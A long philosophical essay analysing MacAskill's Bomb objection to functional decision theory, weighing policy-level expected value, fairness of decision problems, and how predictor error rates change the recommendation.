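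*An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) presents a problem case for CDT. You choose one of three boxes, and Box 3 contains $40. If a very reliable predictor expected you to take Box 3, he put $50 in each of the other two. Otherwise he put $100 in whichever of the two he expected you to leave and nothing in the one he expected you to take. Boxes 1 and 2 always hold $100 between them, so whatever you believe about the prediction, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more. If you follow CDT, you therefore never take the $40, and because the predictor is so reliable, you nearly always leave with nothing.

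Suppose you can either enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face these boxes, with the prediction made after you go in. A causalist who knows how she will choose takes the $35, although she could have entered the other room and received $40. Spencer concludes that CDT is false. The *Trilemma* essay replaces the sums with other outcomes, so that the causalist enters a room where she burns to death, although she could have entered the other room and received a cookie. She burns every time, whereas an FDT agent in Bomb almost never does.

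A causalist could reply that she would take the $40 if she could bind herself to it in advance. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* answers that a theory which lets her stick to a plan here, against her later judgement, also lets her take one box when she can see the million, which means giving up Causal/Evidential Dominance. She might do better to reject the Guarantee Principle, since the $40 is available only in the sense that she could take it, and she knows that she won't. Causalists have also revised their theory to get this problem right, but the revision fails in other problems.

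The wording of Statewise Dominance also favours FDT, because it concerns what you would prefer after learning the state, and an FDT agent would still leave the $1,000 behind after learning that the box was full. If we state dominance in terms of payoffs, as causalists usually do, FDT violates it in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does. FDT then violates two of the principles, and the theories look less evenly matched.

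Still, the argument makes it hard to treat violating Guaranteed Payoffs as an automatic refutation of a theory, since CDT and EDT also lead to choices that look absurd. And rejecting the principle doesn't commit anyone to taking Left. The essay mentions the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought it rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than never having made it. On his view, you leave the $1,000 behind when you can see the million, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but you pay the $100 when you can see the bomb.

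## Comparing the two policies before the prediction is made

FDT's defenders accept that a Left-taker who finds a bomb does worse than a Right-taker who finds one, but they argue that Left-takers almost never find one. To weigh that argument, we need to work out what Left-takers and Right-takers can expect before the predictor runs her simulation.

### The decision tree

We can draw the calculation behind FDT's answer as a tree. As before, assume that you would take Left if it were empty, so that all you have to settle is what you do on seeing a bomb. The tree has four ends:

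- On seeing a bomb, you take Left.
  - With probability 1 − ε, the predictor foresees this and leaves Left empty. You take it and lose nothing.
  - With probability ε, she errs and plants a bomb. You burn and lose B.
- On seeing a bomb, you take Right.
  - With probability 1 − ε, she foresees this and plants a bomb. You pay $100.
  - With probability ε, she errs and leaves Left empty. You take it and lose nothing.

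A Left-taker's expected value is therefore −εB, as in FDT's own calculation, and a Right-taker's is exactly −100(1 − ε).

Being a Left-taker is better if εB is less than 100(1 − ε), that is, if B is less than 100(1 − ε)/ε. At MacAskill's error rate, this limit is the earlier figure of about $10^26, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. The limit would be lower for a less reliable predictor. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million, a Left-taker's expected loss is 10^-17 dollars and a Right-taker's is almost exactly $100.

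B can be below 10^26 even for the many people who would say that no sum of money could make them agree to burn to death, because B depends on the small risks they would run for money. Someone can refuse every offer for her life and still drive across town to save $100 on a television, although she might die in a crash on the way. If the largest risk of burning to death that she would run to save $100 is one in ten million, then B is $1 billion for her. B exceeds 10^26 only if she would refuse to run a risk of one in a trillion trillion for the same $100.

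She might refuse any risk of a horrible death, however small. Then B is infinite, a Left-taker's expected loss is infinite too, and even FDT tells her to take Right. MacAskill's objection doesn't arise for her, but expected utility can't guide her other choices either, because everything she could do carries some chance of a horrible death and expected utility can't rank options that are all infinitely bad. She could rank them by the chance of death alone, but then she would have to give up everything she owned for the slightest reduction in it.

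A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compares the gamble to a button that gives you $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter expects most people not to press it, because people are bad at thinking about tiny chances of disaster, and suspects that Bomb exploits this bias. That may be true, but the bias can't be the only reason people reject Left, because someone who would happily press the button could still refuse to take a box with a bomb in plain view.

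### Demski's criterion

Demski thinks a decision theory should be judged by the values in the tree. In his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says that a theory does well on a problem if its followers get high expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. He also thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". The construction supplies the prior. In Bomb, it consists of the predictor, her simulation and her error rate. MacAskill describes the case after the agent has seen the bomb, but his description implies that things could have gone otherwise, so Demski insists on counting those other outcomes.

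MacAskill objects that any theory can do well in worlds the agent isn't in, if you may choose the worlds. Demski's rule seems to answer this, because the description of the case fixes which worlds count. MacAskill also finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention the criterion in their paper. Demski explains that they concentrated on harder problems, where the agent is uncertain about logical facts and it is unclear what expected utility by the prior would mean.

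Bomb isn't one of those problems, since the only chance event in the tree is an error by the predictor. You can also prefer the Left-taker's policy without supposing anything mathematically impossible. A causalist who ranked the two policies before the simulation ran would also prefer that policy, because her policy would then be a cause of the prediction.

### The best strategy and the best move

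Demski restates the disagreement in terms of game theory. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) describes the kind of game Demski has in mind, a tree in which chance determines the branch at some points, the player chooses it at others, and every endpoint has a utility. Decision points that the player can't tell apart form an "information set", and she has to follow the same strategy at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility for the whole game.

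According to Demski, FDT recommends the strategy that is best overall. CDT also requires each move to be the best one from the point the player has reached, even if this gives her a worse strategy overall.

Following the best policy usually means taking the best act at each step. If you have planned the best route across a city, each turn on it is still the best turn when you get there. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* describes ordinary expected-utility maximisation as basically UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect recall, in which the player never forgets what she has seen and done.

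The two policies lead to different outcomes in Bomb because of the simulation. Discussing a similar problem, cousin_it notes that if a predictor simulates the player, the tree must include a decision point for the simulation. The simulated you and the real you both see a bomb, so their decision points belong to one information set, and no branch of the tree above has the simulation taking Left and the real you taking Right. Tossing a coin at each point wouldn't help. The simulation would take Right half the time, causing the predictor to plant a bomb, and you would take Left in half of those cases, so you would burn about one time in four.

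A causalist would draw a different tree. She treats the simulation as a past event, so its choice is a chance move. Her own choice is a separate decision at the end of a branch where the bomb is already in the box. On that tree, taking Right on seeing a bomb is both the best move and part of the best overall strategy. So the game theory helps FDT only if you have already put the simulation's choice and yours in one information set, which amounts to assuming subjunctive dependence. A commenter under cousin_it's post made the general point that a diagram gives an uncontroversial answer once drawn, but you still need a theory to know how to draw it.

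Even if people agree on the tree, the strategy that is best ex ante is not the only candidate for the solution. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study games in which the player forgets, and discuss two kinds of equilibrium as alternatives to that strategy. One of them combines EDT with a rule for what the player should believe about where she is in the game.

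### The sandwich counterexample

MacAskill offers a counterexample to judging by the prior. You are choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by your prior, but obviously you should eat the hummus. MacAskill thinks FDT, as he understood it from the paper, would have you eat the avocado.

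Demski replies that a policy can depend on what you observe. Suppose your prior gave a 70% chance that you would prefer avocado to hummus, and that a sandwich is worth $5 to you if you prefer it and $2 if you don't. Judged by the prior, always eating avocado is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = $4.10, while eating whichever you turn out to prefer is worth $5. So even judged by the prior, the better policy is to switch to hummus if you learn that you like it better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) states the general rule: an agent who chooses policies can always act as if she had updated on everything she has seen, but an agent who updates can't always act as if she were choosing policies.

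This reply works, and it works for FDT too, since an FDT agent asks what to output on learning that she prefers hummus.

It also shows why judging by the prior leads somewhere strange in Bomb and not at lunch. The value of a policy in Bomb is

P(bomb) × (payoff on seeing a bomb) + P(empty) × (payoff on seeing Left empty)

and the sandwich case has a similar sum, with one term for each thing you might learn about your tastes. What you eat on learning that you prefer hummus has no effect on how likely you were to learn it, or on what you would have eaten otherwise. You can therefore find the best act for each observation separately, which comes to the same thing as updating. In Bomb you can't, because P(bomb) is ε if you are a Left-taker and 1 − ε if you are a Right-taker. What you do on seeing a bomb affects how likely you are to see one.

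### Choosing after the result is known

Defenders often compare someone who takes Left and burns to someone who took a good risk and was unlucky. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote under MacAskill's essay that criticising her is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed, when they should be judged by what they knew when they boarded. Demski uses the example of a gambler who has just lost a trillion-trillion-to-one bet and complains that the bet no longer looks rational.

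A bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. But passengers on a plane that crashes boarded before anyone knew it would crash, and a gambler bets before the result comes in. The agent in Bomb chooses already knowing what each option will bring. She is more like a passenger at the gate who learns for certain that her plane will crash and can change her ticket for $100.

We could repair the analogy by supposing that the airline sabotages a plane only when it expects the passenger to pay $100 to avoid a sabotaged plane. Before the airline made its forecast, the passenger would have done best to be someone who boards regardless. But this case has the same structure as Bomb, so anyone who thinks the agent should take Right will think the passenger should change her ticket.

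Vaniver has a better example, in which the gambler chooses after the toss. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you call it correctly, she pays you $2, but only if she predicts that you would have paid her $1 after a wrong call. You call heads and the coin lands tails. Paying now just costs you $1. Before the toss, however, people who would pay could expect to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, and people who wouldn't could expect nothing. Some people will think you should pay, but paying violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so MacAskill would have to say that you shouldn't.

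Heighn, who has defended FDT in several posts on LessWrong, repeats the plane analogy in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and takes up the question of timing in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022). An imagined critic says there that Left might make sense if you had to choose before knowing what was in the boxes, but that you don't. Heighn answers that you do. The predictor ran a model of your decision procedure before she fixed the contents of the boxes, and whatever you decide now, the model "decided" then. It is therefore a mistake to treat the prediction as fixed while you make up your mind. Heighn adds that FDT agents save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. (The figure printed in the 2022 post has a 9 missing, which would leave them saving it in only a tenth of the cases.)

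This shows that your decision procedure ran early enough to matter, but not that you are choosing in ignorance. When the model ran, the contents of the real box had not been decided, and now you can see them. If you take Left, the model also took Left, and the predictor must have misread the model's choice, because the bomb is in Left.

Counting people can support either side, depending on who is counted. If a trillion trillion Left-takers and as many Right-takers face the predictor, and it errs once in each group, one Left-taker burns and all but one of the Right-takers pay $100. Heighn counts everyone, and by that count the Left-takers do far better as a group. MacAskill can count only the people who see a bomb, who are the one unlucky Left-taker, who loses B, and nearly a trillion trillion Right-takers, who lose $100 each. These people are in the agent's situation, and among them the Right-takers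 do far better.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the two sides interpret the problem differently. Most readers assume that the scene described is real. But a UDT policy also covers observations that never occur, and which ones occur depends partly on the policy. If someone's policy is to take Left, the scene with the bomb almost never occurs outside the predictor's imagination. This explains why the two sides misunderstand each other, but MacAskill can still stipulate that the scene is real, because the predictor's error rate is above zero.

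### From the prior to the agent in front of the bomb

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that neither subjunctive dependence nor choosing between whole policies is enough to make an agent take Left. To act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and you must also stop conditioning on what you have observed. If you see the bomb, update, and then compare policies, you have already ruled out every branch on which being a Left-taker saves you money. The policy of taking Left is then worth −B, so you take Right. A defender of FDT therefore has to justify not updating.

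In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a reason to doubt that it can be justified, using a puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. One box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected you to take it alone. After taking the opaque box or both boxes, you must bet on whether she was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Whatever she predicted, taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong leaves you $50 better off than taking only the opaque box and betting that she was right. Yet on the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, you take only the opaque box and then bet that she was right.

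Schwarz doesn't count this against CDT. You choose the boxes first and the bet later, so you never control both at once. He thinks you should treat your choices at other times like another person's choices. If you can't choose a whole plan, ranking plans misdescribes your situation because it assumes control you don't have. The same reasoning applies to Bomb. Someone who settled her policy before the simulation ran could affect whether there would be a bomb, but the agent looking at the bomb can't. The value of that earlier choice therefore seems to be the value of something she can no longer do.

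An FDT agent would reply that she still controls what her procedure outputs, both in the simulation and now. But even if she does, she can see that this won't remove the bomb in her case, so she would have to care about how her procedure does in cases she knows are not hers. Vaniver is confident about the plane, but he concedes that moving from what your decision causes to everything it is connected with needs a justification, and that the case for doing so has been less compelling than he would like. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* looks for that justification outside decision theory, in something like cooperation with your past self.

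Wei Dai ran into the same difficulty in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Another commenter had argued that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, and that if Right seems correct to her afterward, this is only because she failed to bind herself. Wei Dai answered that such a person could agree with all of this, point out that she had not bound herself, and conclude that it was rational for her to take Right. He wrote that he wasn't sure how to reply to her unless someone could show that it was wrong of her to care only about herself and not about a simulation of her.

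## Judging whether the case is a fair test

A defender of FDT who can't answer the guaranteed-payoffs objection might instead argue that Bomb is an unfair test. Anyone can invent a situation in which a given theory's followers do badly, and we learn nothing about the theory from most of these situations. If Bomb is rigged against FDT in this way, FDT's advice in it doesn't matter much.

### Fairness according to Yudkowsky and Soares

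Causalists made this complaint first. As Yudkowsky and Soares report, Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978, and David Lewis in 1981, that problems like Newcomb's punish people for being rational. They agree that a problem can be rigged. In their example, always choosing the alphabetically first option is a bad rule, but its followers would prosper if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to whether you take one box, however you decide, and you control that choice even if you don't control which decision procedure you run.

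Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. This excludes problems that reward agents for the theory they hold or for what they would do in some other problem. They say that FDT appears to beat CDT and EDT in fair problems, and that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses to a rival. MacAskill's Bomb case is, in effect, an attempt to construct one.

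Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't make their definition of a fair problem exact. Suppose I keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses this game, while a causalist might win. The punishment depends only on what people choose, so the game seems to meet the definition, yet it is obviously rigged against the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with that of a causalist who is punished for choosing the same as a copy of himself. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another. Since I could copy a follower of any theory, no theory does best in every problem that fits the informal definition.

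### A sharper definition

The clearest definition is in Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017), which calls a class of problems fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that gives $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but it would be unfair if it gave $10 to agents who chose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet and nothing to agents who chose X because they wanted money.

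Because the definition refers to policies, the payoff in a fair problem can depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. Formally, a problem is fair if there is a function f such that every agent with policy π has expected payoff f(π), whichever theory led her to adopt π.

Work on updateless decision theory has made the idea of a fair problem exact in some settings. In a LessWrong discussion, *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, cousin_it lists three classes of fair problem, which cousin_it regards as basically equivalent: single-player games with a tree, programs that can ask an oracle whether other programs halt, and formulas in provability logic. None covers ordinary computer programs, and cousin_it leaves that as an open question.

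*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* has a theorem about the provability version. Its updateless agent chooses by looking for proofs about what each act would lead to. In any provably fair problem, she does at least as well as a given rival theory, as long as she can prove what the rival would choose and get. This also suggests that someone could win the game with the copy by being able to prove more than the copy can, since she may then be able to work out what the copy does and do something else.

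### Applying the definition to Bomb

In the repaired version of Bomb, the predictor predicts what you would do if you saw a bomb. Each of the four policies then has a single expected payoff.

| If you see a bomb, take | If you see Left empty, take | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | −εB |
| Left | Right | −εB − 100(1 − ε) |
| Right | Left | −100(1 − ε) |
| Right | Right | −100 |

Bomb is a fair test because the agent's expected payoff depends on which box she would take, not on the theory behind her choice. Someone who always picks the box whose name comes first alphabetically would take Left whatever she sees, so her expected payoff is −εB, the same as an FDT agent's. A believer in FDT who would lose her nerve and take Right can expect to pay $100, like anyone else who would take Right. The predictor does run the agent's algorithm, but uses only its output.

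All this assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about every kind of reasoner. In "agent simulates predictor", the subject of the LessWrong discussion, the predictor can reliably predict only agents with simple enough algorithms. Two agents with the same policy can then get different payoffs, and the participants in the discussion disagree about whether that is fair. Bomb would raise the same doubt if the predictor misread one causalist in a trillion trillion but one FDT agent in ten. But MacAskill gives only one error rate, and nothing in his description suggests that it varies with the agent's theory.

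Bentham's Bulldog imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right. The government would torture a believer even if she took Right in Bomb and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her payoff depends on her opinion, so the law is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition. Bentham's Bulldog also gives a less exotic example, which is that academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT, and this will make you sad.

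These examples don't show that FDT gives bad advice about any choice, but they do count against Yudkowsky and Soares's broader claim that its followers get more of what they want out of life. Whether a theory is good to hold depends partly on how other people treat those who hold it. MacAskill makes this point by imagining a world where people burn FDT's followers at the stake, in which he would hope that his child held some other theory.

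### Is Newcomb's problem unfair in the same way?

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a predictor who puts $1,000,000 in a box for you if and only if you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers get rich. He expects defenders to call this unfair, and answers that Newcomb's problem is "unfair in precisely this way", because the money there also depends on your judgement in a decision problem.

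Yudkowsky and Soares mention almost the same case and exclude it because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem. The case does differ from the law against believing FDT in how an FDT agent can respond, even if excluding it may look like an excuse. Suppose she knows that she will face both predictors and that the second never errs. If she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, she can expect $990,000 from the first predictor and nothing from the second. If she takes both boxes, she can expect $11,000 from the first and $1,000,000 from the second, for a total of $1,011,000. Under FDT she should therefore take both boxes, and she does as well as any causalist. She does worse only if she leaves the second predictor out of her calculation. By contrast, no change in what she chooses would protect her from the law against believing FDT.

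So Newcomb's problem isn't unfair in the way the law is. But Bentham's Bulldog has found a weak point in the definition, because putting the two predictors into one problem turned an unfair case into a fair one. Whether a case is fair can depend on how much of the surrounding story we count as part of the problem.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects more generally that claiming FDT does best in fair problems is a weak argument if one can't define such problems or say why they are interesting. Demski concedes the point about definition, saying that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting in which fairness is defined exactly.

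Supplying the definition makes the claim easy to prove, at least for a theory that ranks whole policies. If every policy has a fixed expected payoff, nobody can expect to do better than an agent who picks the policy with the highest one. But the proof is little help in deciding which theory is true. A causalist could define a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on the act you perform and not on any prediction of it, and CDT would be unbeatable there. FDT's defenders can fairly reply that their theory does equally well in the narrower class and better outside it. However, that advantage matters only if a rational agent should care about her policy's payoffs in situations she isn't in, which causalists deny.

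### Demski's demand for a construction

Demski objects that MacAskill starts from the moment you see the bomb. He thinks a problem should come with its construction, a way of "predictably" putting agents into it. He doesn't claim that Bomb singles out FDT, and he points out that single-player games can't represent an unfair problem, because a game tree contains chance events, the player's moves and the payoffs, but not the player's decision theory.

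FDT's advice depends on how the bomb got there. FDT recommends Right if a murderer puts a bomb in Left regardless of who is coming, but Left if MacAskill's predictor put it there. It is therefore reasonable for someone applying FDT to ask where the bomb came from.

MacAskill's wording only partly answers her, because he doesn't say what the simulation saw. His note makes the problem worse. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* points out that an agent who reads a prediction of her own choice can simply do the opposite, which would make an accurate predictor inaccurate. The commenter thinks a thought experiment that breaks a theory's framework in this way isn't a useful illustration of the theory. This is a good objection to the original wording, but it doesn't apply to the repaired case, where the predictor already allows for how you would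 react to the bomb.

The word "predictably" could still count against Bomb, because the construction puts Right-takers in front of a bomb almost every time but can't reliably do the same for Left-takers. At a million trials a second, you would wait about 32 billion years on average for one Left-taker to find a bomb. If Demski's test required every agent to reach the scene reliably, Bomb would fail it, but so would the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer sees the million only 1% of the time. Demski, however, uses the construction to score the agents, not to reject Bomb.

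You could accept that a problem must specify how its situation arises without accepting that this should determine how the agent's choice is judged. People who compose chess problems normally make sure that legal play could have led to the position, but they ask only for the best move from there, even if a stronger player would never have reached it. MacAskill can treat Bomb in the same way. A defender of FDT will answer that the solver's move isn't linked to how the pieces got where they are, whereas the agent's choice in Bomb is linked to whether she finds a bomb at all. Still, Demski's demand only makes FDT's calculation possible, and doesn't give someone who has already found the bomb a reason to act on the result.

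### Can a very rare case refute a theory?

Another commenter under the same essay thinks Bomb is unfair because it happens in about 0% of futures and the agent succeeds in the rest. Bentham's Bulldog denies that the case's rarity matters.

The rarity of the Bomb case would be a good defence of FDT if FDT were a rule of thumb. "Wear a seat belt" is sound advice even though a belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car. But Yudkowsky and Soares propose FDT as the normative principle for action, meant to hold whatever the agent observes. If it gives the wrong answer on any observation, it is false as a general principle, however rare that observation is. A defender can still insist that "Left" is the right answer and compare the agent to a gambler who made a good bet and lost. Whether or not that is persuasive, it is a claim about what makes a choice right, and it doesn't use the rarity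 of the case as a reason to ignore it.

Nearly every Right-taker finds a bomb, so it is also misleading to say that the case almost never occurs. Finding one is rare only for Left-takers, because the predictor almost always foresees that they would take Left and so leaves no bomb. Saying that Bomb hardly ever happens therefore amounts to saying that Left-takers do better ex ante, which MacAskill can grant.

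Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which FDT's followers usually suffer the loss, so a defender can't excuse the advice by saying that the choice rarely arises. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you and wakes you only if she expects that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. People who would cut off the leg almost always wake, so almost all of them later face the choice and lose a leg. Waking up is very good for you, so FDT recommends cutting off the leg unless losing it is nearly as bad as never waking. A defender might find this easier to accept than burning in Bomb, since you have had thirty good years that you would probably have missed otherwise. But you are already awake when you choose, and you will stay awake if you keep the leg.

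FDT's defenders also have their own reasons not to dismiss far-fetched cases. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against CDT with a story in which Death, who predicts people perfectly, works from an appointment book. They could say that CDT agents do badly there every time, whereas FDT agents do badly in Bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake. That is a real difference in expected utility, but it gives no reason to exclude either case.

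### Whether defenders need the reply

The complaint of unfairness succeeds against Bomb as MacAskill first wrote it, because you can't calculate what FDT recommends without knowing what the predictor simulated. Once the case specifies this, the complaint fails. FDT's defenders are better off without it, because Bomb meets their own definition of a fair problem and FDT wins it by their own measure. Someone who calls Bomb unfair can't claim that result for FDT, and would have trouble defending the transparent version of Newcomb's problem as fair, since its payoff also depends on what the agent would do on seeing what is in the boxes.

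Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case without making excuses of this kind. In it, an agent refuses to pay a blackmailer even though she knows he has wrongly predicted that she would pay, and she will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. They say FDT recommends refusing, and they present this as an advantage of the theory.

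## Changing the predictor's error rate and doubting the setup

Bomb counts as a fair problem, but FDT recommends taking Left only if the predictor is reliable enough. A Left-taker burns more often when the predictor is less reliable, and at some point the risk outweighs the $100 she saves. We calculated the thresholds and probabilities below ourselves; they do not come from the literature on Bomb.

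### How reliable the predictor has to be

From the decision tree, being a Left-taker is the better policy if εB is less than 100(1 − ε). Solving for the error rate gives

ε < 100/(B + 100)

The worse the contents of the box, the more reliable the predictor has to be before FDT recommends Left.

| What taking the loaded box would cost you (B) | FDT recommends Left if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
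| $101 | 49.8% |
| $1,000 | 9.1% |
| $10 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 10 million |

Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. If the predictor errs once in a million predictions, a Left-taker can expect to lose $10 and a Right-taker $100, so FDT recommends Left. If she errs once in ten thousand, a Left-taker can expect to lose $1,000, and FDT recommends Right, as the other theories do. No psychologist can predict people's choices nearly well enough for FDT to recommend Left.

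FDT's advice changes abruptly at the threshold. With the same B, you should pay the $100 if the predictor errs once in 90,000 predictions, and burn if she errs once in 110,000. Elsewhere in his essay, MacAskill objects to another kind of jump, in which a tiny change to a physical process makes it count as a predictor under FDT. Vaniver, commenting under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replied that sensible decisions often change abruptly. If one hotel's price gradually rises past another's, you switch hotels all at once.

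The reply works for the policies because, like the two hotels, they are almost equally good near the threshold. It works less well for someone who already sees the bomb. Taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100, whether the predictor is wrong about one person in 90,000 or one in 110,000.

### Replacing the bomb with a fine

The commenter who compared Bomb to a button with a tiny chance of burning you to death also suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, and perhaps raising the error rate, as a better test. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly objects to thought experiments in which one payoff dwarfs the other. It argues that they tempt us to take the safe option out of fear, which obscures the intuition they are meant to isolate. It makes the same objection to a case of Schwarz's, which sets ruin against paying a blackmailer $1, and to one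 of Yudkowsky's about deflecting an asteroid.

Suppose that Left contains a $1,000 fine, Right still costs $100, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. If a million people of each kind face the predictor, about 10,000 Left-takers pay $1,000 each and about 990,000 Right-takers pay $100 each. The average loss is $10 for Left-takers and $99 for Right-takers, so FDT recommends Left.

Now you look into Left, see the fine, and can pay either $1,000 or $100. Neither outcome is frightening, and people deal with 1% chances all the time. Paying the $1,000 still looks like a mistake, and most people would presumably say so, though anyone who would leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem may disagree. Fear and difficulty reasoning about tiny probabilities may explain why Bomb is so vivid, but MacAskill's objection does not depend on them. The case with the fine is also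 harder to dismiss as a freak event, because one in a hundred people who take Left has to pay it.

Some people might accept Left in the version with the fine but refuse it in Bomb. By FDT's standard, the case for Left is much stronger in Bomb, where being a Left-taker has an expected cost of only 10^-17 dollars if B is $10 million, compared with $10 in the version with the fine. These people must be giving some weight to what will happen to them once they have seen the box. At that point, Left costs $900 more than Right with the fine and nearly $10 million more in Bomb. A defender of FDT can say that fear has driven them from a sound policy, while a critic can say that a mistake is easier to recognise when the stakes are higher. The low-stakes version can't settle which of them is right.

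### Misreading Left-takers and misreading Right-takers

The predictor can misread a Left-taker, in which case she plants a bomb and the Left-taker burns. Or she can misread a Right-taker, in which case she leaves the box empty and the Right-taker saves $100. Call the chances of these errors α and β. Left is the better policy if

αB < 100(1 − β)

The result depends almost entirely on α. If B is $10 million and the predictor never misreads a Right-taker, α has to be below 1 in 100,000. If she misreads half of all Right-takers, that limit only falls to 1 in 200,000.

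MacAskill's original wording gives a single failure rate for the predictor. If this is her overall rate, you may be able to infer very little about α from it. Suppose she has predicted "Right" for a trillion trillion people, only one of whom was a Left-taker. Her single error matches MacAskill's figure exactly, but she was wrong about the only Left-taker she faced. Anyone who knew this, including an FDT agent, would take Right. Neal's predictor who always says "two boxes" gets an impressive score in the same way.

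The predictor's record supports taking Left only if it includes enough Left-takers. If she has made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, the worst possibility is that she made it about a Left-taker. With 100,000 Left-takers in the record, her error rate for them would then be one in 100,000, which is about the highest rate that still supports taking Left when B is $10 million. With only a few hundred, the record wouldn't settle whether to take Left, however many Right-takers she had predicted correctly.

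A record of successes can also be worthless because of how people respond to her predictions. Whatever she predicts comes true for people who would take Left if it were empty and Right if Left held a bomb, so she could toss a coin for each of them and never appear to make a mistake. In the repaired case, her error rate concerns what you would do on seeing a bomb, and by that standard she would be wrong about half of these people. Observers couldn't detect these errors, because the people she misjudges find Left empty and take it, as she predicted.

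*Pragmatic FDT* therefore recommends vetting anyone who claims to be a predictor. The agent should run randomised trials to check that the predictor is tracking people's decisions and not some superficial correlate of them, such as a gene. In Bomb, only the trials with Left-takers matter. To be 95% confident that α is below 1 in 100,000, you would need to see her predict about 300,000 Left-takers without a mistake. For the same confidence that α is below 9.1%, the limit for the fine, you would need only 32.

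The repaired case avoids these problems by stipulating that the predictor has the same tiny error rate for Left-takers and Right-takers. Defenders of FDT need that stipulation as much as MacAskill does, since without it FDT may not recommend Left.

### A predictor who never errs

If ε is zero, a Left-taker never finds a bomb. She takes the empty box for free, and FDT recommends Left however large B is, as long as it is finite. As ε shrinks towards zero, a Left-taker's expected loss shrinks smoothly with it. But for any ε above zero, a Left-taker who does find a bomb still loses B.

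Nate Soares, one of FDT's originators, generalizes from cases like this in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He holds that whether a decision problem is consistent can depend on the agent facing it.

In his example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, in which case she will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. By stipulation, she knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been hit, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, which makes the stipulation true. A CDT or FDT agent normally takes the $100, which makes it false, so nobody can put her in this situation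 by telling her that it is true.

Soares thinks all decision-making works this way. A program that compares its options and outputs the best one would contradict its own code by outputting a worse one. A predictor working out what you will do doesn't yet know which situations are contradictory, so she has to imagine you in some that will turn out to be impossible. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that what you would do in those impossible situations determines how she treats you in reality.

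The argument is persuasive if the predictor in Bomb is infallible. She predicts that you would take Left even if you saw a bomb there, so she leaves Left empty. Your willingness to take the bomb saves you $100, and you never have to act on it. Demski makes the related point, in his comments on MacAskill's essay, that a problem's setup sometimes becomes impossible when the agent in it follows a certain theory, and that this can count in the theory's favor.

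MacAskill's predictor, however, has a failure rate above zero, so an agent who takes Left could still find a bomb there if the predictor made a mistake. The agent therefore can't reason that the scene would be impossible if she took Left. She could take Left and set off the bomb without contradicting anything in the description.

Soares allows for imperfect predictors. He says the point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible "(or at least very unlikely)", and a commenter under MacAskill's essay adapts Soares's title to say that decisions are for making bad outcomes unlikely. But the argument was special because nobody has to live through an impossible situation. Someone may have to live through an unlikely one, and she can ask why its having been unlikely should matter to her now.

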